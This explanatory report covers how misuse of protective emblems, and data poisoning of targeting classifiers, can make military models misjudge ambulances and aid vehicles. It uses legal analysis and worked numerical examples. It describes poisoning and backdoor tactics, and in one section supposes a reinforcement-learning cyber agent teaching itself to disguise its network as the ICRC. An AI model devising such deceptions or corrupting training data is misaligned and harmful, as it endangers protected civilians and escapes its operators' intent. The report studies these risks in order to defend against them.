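# How misuse of medical, press and humanitarian signs can corrupt what a classifier treats as protected

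## What is protected status, and what does a classifier learn about it?

Protected status legally bars the parties to an armed conflict from attacking a particular person or object. Medics, hospitals, ambulances, relief workers and civilian journalists have it. Many display a sign of this status, such as a red cross on a roof or the word PRESS on a vest. Fighters sometimes misuse those signs to move weapons or get close to an enemy.

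Armies now use software to sort drone and camera footage. This software often contains a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. A classifier works from pictures and measurements, not from anyone's legal entitlement to protection, and the sign on a vehicle may stand out more than anything else about it. If the examples include enough signs used by people not entitled to them, the classifier can learn to treat the sign as a mark of safety, which any fighter could paint on, or as a mark of danger, which puts real medics at risk. No deployed emblem classifier is publicly known to have gone wrong in this way. The concern rests on the law, on how learning from examples works, and on experiments with other systems.

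### Who has protected status

The main definitions are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts. Its text appears in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). A medical unit is any military or civilian establishment, fixed or mobile, organised for medical purposes, such as a hospital, blood transfusion centre or medical store. A medical transport is any means of transportation "assigned exclusively to medical transportation" and controlled by a competent authority of one of the parties to the conflict.

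Protection depends on what a vehicle is for and who is responsible for it. A pickup truck that a health ministry sets aside for one week to move the wounded is a medical transport for that week, even though it looks like any other pickup. During that week it may carry only patients, medical staff, equipment and supplies, as Gillard explains in *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict* (2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. Civilian medical units must also belong to a party to the conflict or be recognised and authorised by one. Gillard found hardly any examples of parties recognising such units, and states seem willing to extend some of the protection to all health facilities as a matter of policy.

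The duty to "respect and protect" medical units and transports applies in civil wars as well as international ones, according to *When loss of protection does not permit attack*, a 2026 article on the same body of law. Relief workers have a similar entitlement under Article 71 of the Protocol, subject to the approval of the party on whose territory they work. Article 79 classes journalists simply as civilians, and they keep a civilian's protection as long as they do nothing that adversely affects that status.

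### What the signs do

The distinctive emblems are the red cross, red crescent and red crystal on a white ground, and treaties regulate their use. The emblems make protection visible but do not create it. According to an annex to the Protocol, the rules on identification "do not in and of themselves establish the right to protection".

So nobody has to display an emblem, according to the emblem chapter of the Chatham House paper, and an unmarked ambulance has the same protection as a marked one. After a series of Taliban attacks on medical vehicles and staff, Danish forces in Afghanistan recommended that their medics stop displaying the emblem. In some recent wars, both armed forces and medical organisations left their facilities and vehicles unmarked because they feared that the emblem was drawing fire. Where honest medics have removed their crosses, the crosses that still appear in footage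 collected for a classifier may come from an unrepresentative set of vehicles.

A red cross on an ammunition truck gives the truck no protection. Only units and people entitled to protection may use the emblem, and they need separate authorisation to do so. Anyone else who displays it is misusing it, and misuse with intent to betray the enemy's trust can amount to perfidy, which has its own rules.

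Treaty rules also cover some other signs. Civil defence organisations use a blue triangle on an orange ground. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Distinctive or protective emblems, signs and signals* notes that the United Nations emblem may not be used without the UN's authorisation. But the Protocol gives journalists only an identity card, and the PRESS marking on a vest or car is a custom, not a treaty emblem. Most aid organisations' logos aren't treaty emblems either. Their staff may be as protected as a Red Cross nurse, but the logo on their truck has no fixed legal meaning that a programmer could look up. In this report, "protective mark" means any of these signs, whether or not a treaty covers it.

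### How a medical unit loses protection

Protection for medical units is strong but conditional. The ICRC's *Reaffirming IHL's specific protection of hospitals* (2025) speaks of "particularly stringent cumulative conditions" for losing it (IHL is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict). Under Article 13 of the Protocol they come in order:

1. Someone uses the unit to commit acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian function.
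2. The opposing party gives a warning and, whenever appropriate, sets a reasonable time limit.
3. The warning goes unheeded.

The same rules cover medical vehicles. Harmful acts include storing ammunition in a hospital, sheltering able-bodied fighters there, and using an ambulance to report on troop positions. Article 13 expressly excludes several things that look military from this category: light individual weapons that staff carry to defend themselves or their patients, armed guards at the door, small arms taken from the wounded and not yet handed in, and the presence of wounded fighters.

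Even when all three conditions hold, an attack may still be unlawful. The unit then has the standing of an ordinary civilian object, and Gillard stresses that an enemy may attack it only if the misuse has made it a military objective. To be one, it must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying or capturing it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Fighters who run a cable from a hospital's electricity supply into their tunnels commit a harmful act, but that probably doesn't make the relevant part of the hospital a military objective. Gillard notes that some lawyers draw the line between harmful acts and military objectives differently. If part of the hospital does become a military objective, the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to patients and staff against the military advantage.

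Gillard could find no reports of the required warning before attacks on medical facilities in Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen or Myanmar, and the public warnings in Gaza did not identify the alleged acts clearly enough. Some military manuals also drop the warning requirement for troops who are returning fire. In Gillard's reading, an opposing force should let an ambulance finish its journey if it carries both wounded people and weapons but poses no immediate threat. If an institution's vehicles systematically carry weapons, its whole fleet becomes less trusted and will probably face more searches and tighter movement restrictions until the misuse stops.

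The warning stage applies to medical and civil defence units. A journalist is a civilian like any other and loses protection by taking a direct part in the fighting.

### A classifier for vehicles

Suppose an army films the roads behind a front line with drones and wants software to rank the vehicles. This example and its numbers are invented.

For each vehicle, the program takes in four *features*, or measurable properties. Three describe the vehicle's conduct: whether its route leads towards a military position, whether it is moving unusually fast, and whether weapons are visible. The fourth is whether it bears a protective mark. Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Analysts have given every vehicle in old footage a *label*, hostile or not hostile.

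The program multiplies each feature by a *weight*, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. That number is the threat score, which expresses how likely the vehicle is to be hostile:

threat score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3 + 1.5 × route + 1 × speed + 3 × weapons + w × mark

The −3 is a starting value that gives a vehicle with none of the four features a score near 0.05. The letter w stands for the weight on the mark. The army also picks a *threshold*, here 0.7, and any vehicle that scores above it goes to an officer as a possible target.

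For example, two marked vehicles are driving fast towards the front. One is an ambulance going to collect the wounded, and the other is a truck with visible weapons. Their scores depend on w as follows.

| Weight on the mark (w) | Ambulance, no weapons | Marked truck with weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| −2 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| +2 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

Everyone's conduct is the same in every row. When the cross has a weight of 0, the ambulance passes and the truck is referred to the officer. With a weight of −2, the armed truck falls below the threshold, so its painted cross protects it. With a weight of +2, the ambulance becomes a possible target, though it would have scored 0.38 without the cross.

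This does not mean that w should be 0. A mark is often genuine evidence, and Article 18 of the Protocol requires each party to endeavour to adopt methods for recognising marked medical units. But the law rules out treating the mark as conclusive in either direction.

The conduct features can also mislead. If a guard with a rifle rides in the ambulance, the "weapons" feature becomes 1, and with w at 0 the ambulance scores 0.92, the same as the truck. In law, the guard's rifle does not affect the ambulance's protection. In a real-world example from Gillard, a hospital admits many wounded fighters at once, and an enemy tracking the cluster of signals from their mobile phones may conclude that the building houses a communications unit. Hospital managers could explain the signals if they had a channel to the other side, but the score has no way to take their explanation into account, and none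 of its four inputs records whether anybody gave a warning.

### How the weights get their values

Nobody types in the weights. The program starts with arbitrary ones and goes through the labelled examples. For each example it compares its score with the label, counting hostile as 1 and not hostile as 0, and shifts the weight of every feature that was present by a small fraction of the gap:

new weight = old weight + step size × (label − score)

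When w is −2, the armed truck's score is 0.62. Its label is 1, so the gap is 0.38. With a step size of 0.1, the weights on route, speed, weapons and mark all rise by 0.038, and so does the starting value. The analyst wrote "hostile" only because of the weapons, but the weight on the red cross rises just as much as the weight on weapons. Other examples are needed to correct this. Armed trucks without a mark raise the weight on weapons and leave the weight on the mark unchanged, while harmless ambulances bring the weight on the mark back down. If the records contain few such examples, little corrects the error.

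*Retraining* means running this process again with newer footage. An army has good reason to retrain because vehicles, roads and tactics change during a war. But fighters' recent behavior can then change the scores that medics later receive.

Real image classifiers have millions of weights, and usually none of them represents "mark" alone. When none does, the influence of a red cross is spread across many weights, so an engineer cannot find it by reading one of them.

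### Spurious correlation and data poisoning

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but does not reflect what makes the label true. Suppose most of the army's footage of marked vehicles comes from one district where fighters had stolen a fleet of ambulances and used them to carry ammunition hidden under blankets. The analysts found out later and correctly labelled those vehicles hostile. The ammunition never appeared on camera, so the "weapons" feature is 0 in every case. The mark is one of the few remaining features that can account for the label, so its weight rises. If the footage had come instead from a quiet rear area where every marked vehicle was harmless, the weight would have fallen well below zero, even though the labels would have been just as accurate.

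*A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, a 2026 Just Security article on US targeting software, raises the possibility that a similar problem, involving water containers rather than emblems, has already led to civilian deaths. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into a car, along with nine other civilians. In November 2023 an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and three granddaughters in southern Lebanon whose family had also been loading water. The US military had used software that searched surveillance video for patterns associated with past car bombs, and the article suggests that loading jugs may have matched such a pattern. This is a guess, and the article acknowledges that outsiders cannot know how either target was selected. The strikes show how an innocent act can resemble the visible part of a hostile one, but neither is evidence that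 a classifier failed.

Data poisoning means changing what a model learns by influencing its training data. In the vehicle example, an intruder could break into the archive and swap labels. Fighters could do it without touching a computer by driving weapons past the drones in marked trucks, expecting the footage to be used in the next retraining. Fighters who use an ambulance only to get through a checkpoint may not be thinking about software, but footage of them changes the weights in the same way. Just Security acknowledges that bad actors might misuse emblems or poison training data to provoke public condemnation, but answers that an enemy's crimes do not cancel the duty to protect civilians.

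### Software that recognises emblems

A machine can find a red cross in a clear picture without much difficulty. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, ran Faster R-CNN, a widely used open-source object detector, on video of a mobile military hospital. The detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds. It marked tents and vehicles, and inside some of those boxes it marked red crosses with smaller boxes. With a simple rule, a system could infer from the nested boxes that the cross was on the tent.

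Devitt and colleagues argue that software that only identified protected objects, and never proposed targets, could catch some human mistakes before a strike. Their motive was a record of such mistakes: US forces struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, and the Saudi-led coalition hit several hospitals in Yemen, although the hospitals had reported their positions and were on no-strike lists.

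The demonstration only weakly supports that hope, because it is an annotated picture with no accuracy figure and doesn't show how well the detector would work in dust, at a distance or in the dark. Devitt and colleagues point out that a coloured marking may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor. (The Protocol's annex has long had a remedy, which is to paint the red part of the emblem over black primer so that infrared instruments can pick it out.) A detector that finds the cross on a hospital tent will find it just as readily on an ammunition truck. Devitt and colleagues expect honest errors of this kind to be infrequent, and suggest new legal restrictions related to perfidy for deliberate misuse. They also recommend protecting training images and labels from tampering, and not starting from weights derived from unverified data. Those precautions are sensible against someone who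 gets into the stored data, but they would not stop anyone from staging a scene in front of the camera.

A Just Security article argues that the US Defense Department has no specific requirement to ensure that targeting algorithms recognise humanitarian actors, and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. This is the article's assessment, not an official finding. The department does have ethical principles for AI, and its Directive 3000.09 requires legal review of autonomous weapons. The article recommends that the department add pass/fail tests for emblems.

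The article also states that emblems and aid logos "appear to be absent" from military training sets, or that models treat them as background noise. Outsiders can hardly check this, since the training sets are secret. It is plausible, because much battlefield footage shows combat at the front, and it would be especially bad for aid workers. They travel in organised convoys and armoured vehicles, work from guarded compounds, use a lot of radio equipment and stay in regular contact with armed groups to avoid being hit, so on conduct alone they can look much like soldiers. If a training set holds only a handful of marked vehicles, the weight a model learns to put on the mark depends on what those few were doing.

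## What does the law forbid when a protected sign is misused?

Fighters who misuse a protective sign can break two rules of Additional Protocol I. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to trust in a legal protection while intending to betray that trust. Article 38 forbids improper use of the red cross and similar signs, even when it deceives or harms no one. States adopted both articles in 1977 with human enemies in mind, and neither mentions software or training data.

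### Perfidy and lawful tricks

For perfidy, four things have to be true at once, according to CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, a legal exercise from NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence:

1. The deception concerns a protection that the law of armed conflict actually provides.
2. It invites an adversary to trust in that protection.
3. The deceiver intends to betray that trust.
4. The adversary suffers death, injury or, on some views, capture as a result.

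The exercise applies these conditions to invented cyber operations, and some deadly deceptions don't meet them. In one, State A breaks into State B's tracking system and swaps the two armies' symbols. B's pilots suspend an air strike because they have conflicting information about whose troops are below them, and B's ground forces take significant casualties. This isn't perfidy, because the law of war doesn't protect soldiers from fire by their own side. In another, A takes over a Red Cross phone app and announces that aid will arrive beside a bridge. Thousands of civilians gather, B's reinforcements can't cross, and B's soldiers on the far side die in A's attack. This doesn't meet the second condition, because the people who trusted the message were civilians, not the adversary.

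Article 37 expressly allows ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. A ruse can deceive as thoroughly as perfidy and kill as many people, but perfidy exploits the enemy's obedience to the law. Branches covering a truck keep a soldier from seeing it, while a red cross leads a soldier who does see the truck to hold fire because the law requires it.

The article's examples of perfidy are faking a truce, surrender or wounds, pretending to be a civilian, and using the signs of the United Nations or a neutral state. These are only examples, so misusing the red cross can also be perfidy even though it isn't listed. The ICRC points out that under Article 85 perfidious use of the emblems is a grave breach of the Protocol, which makes it a war crime.

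### Which harms count

Lawyers disagree about the fourth condition. As CCDCOE reports, the ICRC holds that capturing an enemy by perfidy violates customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Protocol. The United States, which has not joined, accepts that customary law forbids killing and wounding by perfidy, but not capture. Neither view covers damage to property, so saboteurs who use a fake ambulance to reach an unattended radar and blow up the radar haven't committed prohibited perfidy.

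A failed attempt doesn't break the rule against perfidy. If a gunman steps out of a fake ambulance, fires and misses, the result the rule requires hasn't occurred. In *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, Corn calls this illogical because the real wrong is exploiting an enemy's respect for the law. Corn proposes that states recognise attempted perfidy as an offence.

Corn also notes that prosecutors have brought very few perfidy cases, so it is unclear how directly the deception must lead to the harm. Suppose guards at a checkpoint trust the cross on one of the stolen ambulances from the previous section and wave it through, with ammunition hidden under blankets. Two days later, a round it carried kills a soldier at the front. The law does not settle whether the deception caused that death. If it didn't, the smugglers have committed what Kwik (2024) calls "simple perfidy" in *Is wearing these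 sunglasses an attack?*, using the lawyer Sean Watts's term for a betrayal of trust that brings only a military advantage.

### Improper use

The smugglers had in any case broken Article 38 before they reached the checkpoint. The article bans improper use, which means any use other than the one the sign is intended for, and CCDCOE describes the ban as absolute. Case Matrix Network, an online database on war crimes law, lists examples from a US Army manual, including carrying ammunition in a marked vehicle, firing from a marked tent and using a hospital as an observation post.

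The same database records the trial of Heinz Hagendorf after the Second World War, on a charge that he had "wrongfully used the Red Cross emblem in a combat zone" by firing at American soldiers from a marked German ambulance. As worded, the charge did not allege that the shots hit anyone. The law report on the trial described a more flagrant misuse as hard to conceive, and stressed that nobody had attacked the ambulance crew, so the shooting was not self-defence.

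A German court's 1921 judgment on a First World War sinking shows why the law bans misuse of a protected sign even before anyone is hurt. Patzig, a German submarine commander, had torpedoed the marked hospital ship *Llandovery Castle* against orders. According to the court, which tried two of his lieutenants, Patzig had received information that enemy hospital ships were carrying troops and munitions, and presumed that this one was too. A classifier might generalise from its training footage in much the same way.

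Article 38 covers the distinctive emblems, other signs and signals that the treaties provide for, the UN emblem, and other internationally recognised protective signs such as the flag of truce. It probably doesn't cover PRESS vests or most aid logos, which aren't treaty signs. A fighter who puts on a fake PRESS vest is pretending to be a civilian. That is perfidy if an enemy dies as a result, but if the fighter only wants to get past a camera unharmed, it may break neither Article 38 nor the ban on perfidy. Journalists and most aid workers therefore have less legal protection against impostors than medics do.

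### When the victim of the trick is a machine

Articles of War's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by the legal scholars Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, begins with an imagined convoy. An army's surveillance system classifies it as medical because the vehicles transmit recognised humanitarian codes, move like an evacuation and have digital signatures that match entries in a protected registry. The system recommends holding fire, and a second automated system, which controls the weapons, accepts the recommendation. Minutes later the convoy, made up entirely of uncrewed carriers, releases armed drones that kill and injure the defenders.

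No person on the defending side believed the convoy was medical, so it is unclear whether the deception was perfidy. Article 37 refers to leading an adversary "to believe", and on a narrow reading only a human can believe or trust anything. The experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, disagreed on this point. CCDCOE illustrates the disagreement with a commander who has diabetes and wears a wireless insulin pump. The enemy's malware identifies itself to the pump as a legitimate medical provider and orders a fatal overdose. Some of the experts thought that gaining a computer system's confidence was enough for perfidy, while others thought the word "confidence" applies only to humans.

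Kwik took the narrow view in 2024, reasoning that machines can't be fooled because they only execute their programming. But Kwik allowed that one could treat the machine as an extension of its owner's will, and saw a better case for perfidy where a human operator cancels a strike because of the false classification. The narrow view therefore has the awkward consequence that the same fake convoy would be perfidious if an officer read the classification before holding fire, but not if the weapons system acted on it directly. In the previous section's vehicle example, a weight of −2 on the mark keeps the armed truck below the threshold, so no officer sees it and, on the narrow view, the painted cross has not deceived anyone.

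White, Kwik and Velenczei defend a functional reading instead. They ask whether the false signal induced the other side, human or machine, to act as the duty to protect requires. For them, a system that withholds an otherwise lawful attack because it has classified the target as protected counts as relying on the signal. They argue that the ban exists to keep legal signals reliable enough for soldiers to go on respecting them. They define "AI-to-AI perfidy" narrowly. One system must simulate a protected cue, aim it at the other side's recognition software, trigger restraint and exploit it to cause human harm. The intent must come from the people who design or direct the system.

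This argument concerns what Article 37 should mean, and no court has adopted it. A state interpreting its own treaty duties can fairly easily accept a reading based on purpose. A criminal court has less freedom to do so, because the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires judges to construe crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy.

### The compliance paradox

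White, Kwik and Velenczei support the functional reading with what they call a compliance paradox: the more faithfully an army's systems follow protective signals, the more easily an enemy can exploit those systems by faking the signals. In the vehicle example, the negative weight that protects the real ambulance also protects the armed truck. If the law permitted that exploit, armies would have a strong incentive to make their systems discount protective signals, leaving the people who need those signals less protected.

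White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that software's weakness is its consistency. An enemy can probe a system that applies a rule the same way every time, work out what satisfies the rule, and then use the same trick against a whole fleet. Software may still be harder to fool than soldiers in one respect, since it feels no pity for the wounded.

The incentive is real, but some of these exploits would still be illegal under the narrow reading. Displaying a false red cross is improper use whether a person or a machine sees it. Article 38 also covers the signals that the Protocol's annex specifies for medical transports, so if the convoy's codes were among them, transmitting them was already illegal. CCDCOE considers it less clear whether the ban extends to digital portrayals of the emblem. A legal ban removes the incentive only if armies expect their enemies to obey it. An army whose enemy regularly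 fakes ambulances has the same reason to distrust the cross whether or not lawyers call this perfidy.

The choice between the readings matters most when the attacker uses no recognised sign. An attacker might find a burst of apparently random noise that an enemy classifier takes for a medical convoy, or a pattern of network traffic that it associates with an aid organisation. Article 38 has no sign to protect in these cases, and a human observer would notice nothing. White, Kwik and Velenczei would still call this perfidy if the attacker engineered the input to exploit the protection, though they concede that perfidy then becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary electronic warfare.

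Intent is also harder to prove here. Soldiers who sew patches on their uniforms to stop a classifier from labelling them "soldier" may not know whether it now labels them "tree", "civilian" or "ICRC personnel", because they can't see its output. Kwik suggests that an intent to abuse legal protection is easier to establish when someone deliberately makes the classifier assign a protected label than when they only want to avoid the label "soldier".

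### Software that discovers the trick by itself

So far a human has planned every deception. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Articles of War, 2025), Kwik and the defence technologist Adriaan Wiese consider software that might devise one unprompted. They discuss autonomous cyber defence agents, programs that detect intrusions into a military network and choose the response. Developers may train such an agent by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and repeats those that bring it closer to a goal, such as fewer successful attacks.

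Many of these agents can set up decoys that imitate another organisation's systems. An agent might learn from historical data that attackers hit ICRC systems less often, or from the internet that the ICRC enjoys "protection". If disguising its own network as the ICRC's reduces attacks by a law-abiding opponent, the agent has a reason to do so, even though its designers never thought of it. Kwik and Wiese infer this from what such agents can do, not from an incident.

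Perfidy would be hard to establish here because it requires an intent to betray, and a purely defensive trick rarely kills or injures anyone. The ban on improper use requires neither intent nor harm. Kwik and Wiese's initial assessment is that it makes no legal difference whether the operators foresaw the misuse, or whether the deceived attacker was a person or another program. Their reasoning fits the red cross better than some other signs, because Article 38 bans any improper use of the red cross but only deliberate misuse of other internationally recognised signs, such as the flag of truce and the emblem for cultural property.

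The law is also unsettled on what counts as displaying a sign on a network. A fake website with a red cross is a fairly clear case, but a copied internet address or a pattern of metadata is not. If the agent posed as an ordinary civilian network instead, Kwik and Wiese think the disguise would seem permissible when used purely for defence, since the ban on feigning civilian status applies mainly to killing, injuring and capturing. They recommend further training on human-labelled examples to mark certain identities as off limits, and a digital emblem that would be hard for an agent to forge.

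### Spoiling tomorrow's model

In all the cases above, someone misuses a sign, or a signal that works like one, to gain an immediate advantage. Planting data so that an enemy's next model misclassifies the sign is a different act, even though the two can look identical on video.

The table applies the rules to several versions of these acts. The first two rows follow fairly directly from the rules. The other four are inferences from the rules' wording and the legal arguments discussed below, because no court has decided such a case.

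| Act | Perfidy | Improper use | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting soldiers from a marked ambulance | Yes, if the trick leads to a death or injury | Yes | Yes |
| Smuggling ammunition in a marked ambulance | Only if it leads to a harm that counts | Yes | No |
| Staging armed, marked trucks for enemy cameras in wartime | Probably not | Yes | Only if violent results are foreseeable |
| Staging the same scene before any war | No | Yes, under the 1949 Geneva Convention | No |
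| Relabelling stored pictures of real ambulances in wartime | Probably not | Unclear | Only if violent results are foreseeable |
| Relabelling the same pictures before any war | No | Unclear | No |

Planting data does not fit the definition of perfidy well. Fighters who want a model to learn that red crosses are dangerous are trying to destroy the enemy's confidence in the sign, not invite it, and their weapons have to be visible for the model to learn this. If they instead want the model to learn that a sign is safe, so that they can attack under it later, the betrayal happens in the later attack. That attack can be perfidious, at least on the functional reading, but planting the data only prepares for it.

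Kwik would count tampering with an enemy's AI as an attack in its own right if the party responsible either intends violent results or can reasonably foresee them. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence", and changing a training set is not violent in itself, but lawyers working on cyber operations have increasingly looked at effects instead. The classification matters because a party that launches an attack must verify its targets, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage and take precautions, while a party that only interferes with enemy equipment has much lighter duties.

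The two ways of corrupting an emblem classifier have different legal results under this test. Suppose a party teaches an enemy's model to treat the red cross as hostile because it wants civilian ambulances destroyed and the enemy disgraced. In Kwik's framework, that party is attacking civilians, and possibly committing a war crime, even though the enemy's weapons do the killing. If the party only wants the enemy to waste ammunition and doesn't care on what, whether this is an attack on civilians depends on how foreseeable the harm is. Teaching the model that the cross means safety makes the enemy's system less violent, so this is harder to call an attack unless serious damage to military capacity also counts as one.

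Delay weakens the case further. In one of Kwik's examples, a party tampers with an enemy system and makes it more aggressive, but the enemy will not use it until the following month, and then at its own discretion. Kwik considers the eventual harm too abstract for the party to calculate, though the party may still have breached its duty to take constant care to spare civilians. For the same reason, Kwik thinks poisoning is generally less likely to qualify as an attack than tricks that work at once. The exception is a backdoor, which is poisoning that leaves a hidden trigger in the model, because whoever holds the trigger can choose when the error occurs. Fighters who stage a scene for a drone have far less control because they don't know whether analysts will keep the footage, how they will label it or when the army will retrain the model.

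Kwik still places more responsibility on the tamperer than the *Oslo Manual* does, a 2020 text by a group of legal experts. When a hacker merely foresees that a weapon will start to strike indiscriminately, the manual appears to leave an attacker's duties with the army that uses the weapon. Kwik would transfer them to the hacker, because even a careful army may not be able to detect the tampering before something goes wrong. Either way, the army must keep checking its systems for problems it could reasonably find.

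### Poisoning before a war begins

These rules all presuppose a war. Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), by Samuel White, argues that data poisoning is mainly a peacetime activity, done long before anyone uses the model in combat. The law of armed conflict starts to apply when a conflict begins, and harm that appears during the war does not bring the earlier poisoning under that law. Human rights law may cover some poisoning of civilian systems, but White points to its limits when a state acts outside its own territory, when nobody can prove who was responsible, and when the harm doesn't fall on identifiable individuals.

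The gap is narrower for the red cross than this general account suggests. The First Geneva Convention of 1949, excerpted in the ICRC's *Emblem*, forbids use of the emblem "either in time of peace or in time of war" except for the purposes it lists, such as marking medical units. Article 53 extends the ban to individuals and companies, whatever their purpose, and Article 54 requires states to prevent and repress such abuses at all times. A state therefore breaks the Convention if it paints red crosses on weapons trucks in peacetime for a rival's satellites to photograph, even if nobody has yet trained a model on the images.

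The Convention is much less help against someone who breaks into an archive and changes the labels on genuine pictures of ambulances. The intruder hasn't painted an emblem on anything or impersonated anyone, and it would be hard to argue that changing a label counts as using the emblem. The peacetime ban also doesn't cover PRESS vests or most aid organisations' logos, so staging their misuse before a war falls into the gap White describes.

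White proposes to fill this gap with the Martens Clause, which has appeared in treaties on the law of war since 1899. In cases the treaties don't cover, the clause keeps people under the protection of basic principles of humanity. White would ask whether deliberately corrupting data is compatible with those principles when it foreseeably harms civilian systems or undermines later compliance with the law. The answer would depend partly on how foreseeable the harm is, how essential the affected system is to civilians, and whether the damage can be undone. The orthodox objection is that the clause belongs to the law of armed conflict and so has no force in peacetime either. White takes this objection seriously and concedes that, even if the clause does apply, it would supply no detailed rules and would not help identify who poisoned the data.

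## How does misuse in the field change a trained model?

Misuse of a red cross affects a classifier only if someone films the vehicle, keeps the footage and labels it, and an army trains on the result. Things can go wrong at each step, but only planting records deliberately requires an enemy who has the software in mind. Ordinary misuse requires fighters who break the law, though they may never have heard of the model. The other three routes require only careless collection: recording some vehicles more fully than others, defining "hostile" too broadly, and retraining on the model's own output.

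### Accurate records of real misuse

In an invented example, an army watches every vehicle on certain roads for a month and correctly labels each one as hostile or not. It counts 1,000 vehicles with a protective mark, of which 10 are hostile, and 10,000 without one, of which 500 are hostile. The *base rate* of hostility, meaning how common it is before anyone examines a particular vehicle, is 1% among marked vehicles and 5% among unmarked ones.

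The simplest classifier for these data is the vehicle model from the first section without its three conduct features. The total z, which the model converts into a threat score, is then b + w × mark, where b is the starting value and w is the weight on the mark. Training sets b and w so that the score equals the share of hostile vehicles in each group. This happens when z is the natural logarithm of the group's odds, which are the number of hostile vehicles divided by the number of harmless ones. For unmarked vehicles, b = ln(500/9,500) = −2.944. For marked vehicles, b + w = ln(10/990) = −4.595. Subtracting gives w = −1.65, so a red cross divides the odds that a vehicle is hostile by about five.

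More misuse would raise the weight, w. If 50 of the 1,000 marked vehicles were hostile, both groups would have a base rate of 5% and w would be 0. With more than 50, w would be positive. The model would be accurate about the traffic, even though a genuine ambulance would have the same legal protection as before.

### Recording incidents but not ordinary trips

Few archives are this complete. Price and Ball (2014) point out in *Big Data, Selection Bias, and Mortality* that conflict records are almost always partial. The omissions can follow a pattern that distorts what the data seem to show.

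Suppose the army keeps footage of every hostile vehicle, but analysts rarely save footage of an ambulance driving to a clinic and back. They keep footage of 40 of the 990 harmless marked vehicles and 4,500 of the 9,500 harmless unmarked ones.

| Vehicles | Hostile | Harmless | Share hostile | Log of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All marked | 10 | 990 | 1% | −4.595 |
| All unmarked | 500 | 9,500 | 5% | −2.944 |
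| Marked, in the archive | 10 | 40 | 20% | −1.386 |
| Unmarked, in the archive | 500 | 4,500 | 10% | −2.197 |

A model trained on the archive learns a weight for the cross of w = −1.386 + 2.197 = +0.81, so the cross now multiplies the odds of hostility by 2.25. The model treats a sign of protection as evidence of danger, even though every label in the archive is true.

Kundu, Morrison and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data*, give a formula for this kind of error:

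log odds in the archive = true log odds + ln(r)

Here r is the chance that the archive includes a hostile vehicle divided by the chance that it includes a harmless one. For marked vehicles r is 1 ÷ (40/990), or 24.75, and for unmarked vehicles it is 2.11. The difference between their logarithms is 2.46, which is the whole distance from −1.65 to +0.81. If analysts had kept the same fraction of harmless vehicles in both groups, r would be the same for both, and only the starting value would have moved. Ten times as much footage would still show 20% and 10% if analysts kept the same habits.

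Public data on violence against medics and aid workers leave out uneventful trips by design. Humanitarian Outcomes' *Aid Worker Security Database (AWSD) Codebook* (2026) describes a database of major incidents only, such as killings, kidnappings and serious injuries, so a convoy that delivers its food and drives home leaves no entry. If a source mentions that a vehicle was clearly marked, the database records this in a private column. *Methodologies for evaluating impacts of attacks on health in conflict*, by Haar, Fast and colleagues (2026), reports that the Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition (SHCC) and the group Insecurity Insight documented more than 3,600 attacks on health care in 2024. SHCC's *Unrelenting Violence* (2022) records ambulances that were destroyed, damaged, stolen, stopped or delayed.

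Data on attacks on health care also include misuse. Haar and colleagues count exploiting the medical emblem as such an attack, and WHO's *Attacks on health care initiative* (2020) lists the militarisation of a health facility. These organisations collect the data to document harm, and there is no sign that any army trains targeting software on them. But an army that built its archive from incident reports would leave out the same uneventful trips.

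### A medical model that reversed

Selective recording has reversed real models in medicine. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. The ECGs came from patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test for blocked arteries. The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

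Among catheterised patients, the models scored 0.74 to 0.77 at predicting who would get a stent or bypass. Among untested patients, they scored 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting serious cardiac events within 30 days, and the patients they rated as riskier tended to do better.

Schubert and colleagues blame the way doctors chose whom to test. Doctors tested patients with normal-looking ECGs mainly when something else was alarming, such as symptoms or a blood result, so among tested patients a normal ECG could be associated with disease. An army would create the same pattern if it kept film of vehicles marked with a cross mainly when an informant had reported weapons on board, because the model would have the cross as an input but not the informant's report.

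The comparison is imperfect because nobody knew which untested patients had blocked arteries, so the researchers used a different outcome for them. But they also found the reversal in a simulation where they knew every probability. It occurred only when testing was selective and the ECG could not reveal some cases of disease. Those hidden cases correspond to ammunition concealed under blankets in a vehicle.

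### Correcting the sample

Engineers can correct for selective recording by weighting each archived vehicle to represent the missing ones like it. The 40 harmless marked vehicles represent 990, so each counts 24.75 times in training. Each harmless unmarked vehicle counts 2.11 times and each hostile vehicle once. The weighted totals then match those on the road, and w returns to −1.65. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) shows that this correction is exact if engineers know each example's chance of selection and that chance is never zero.

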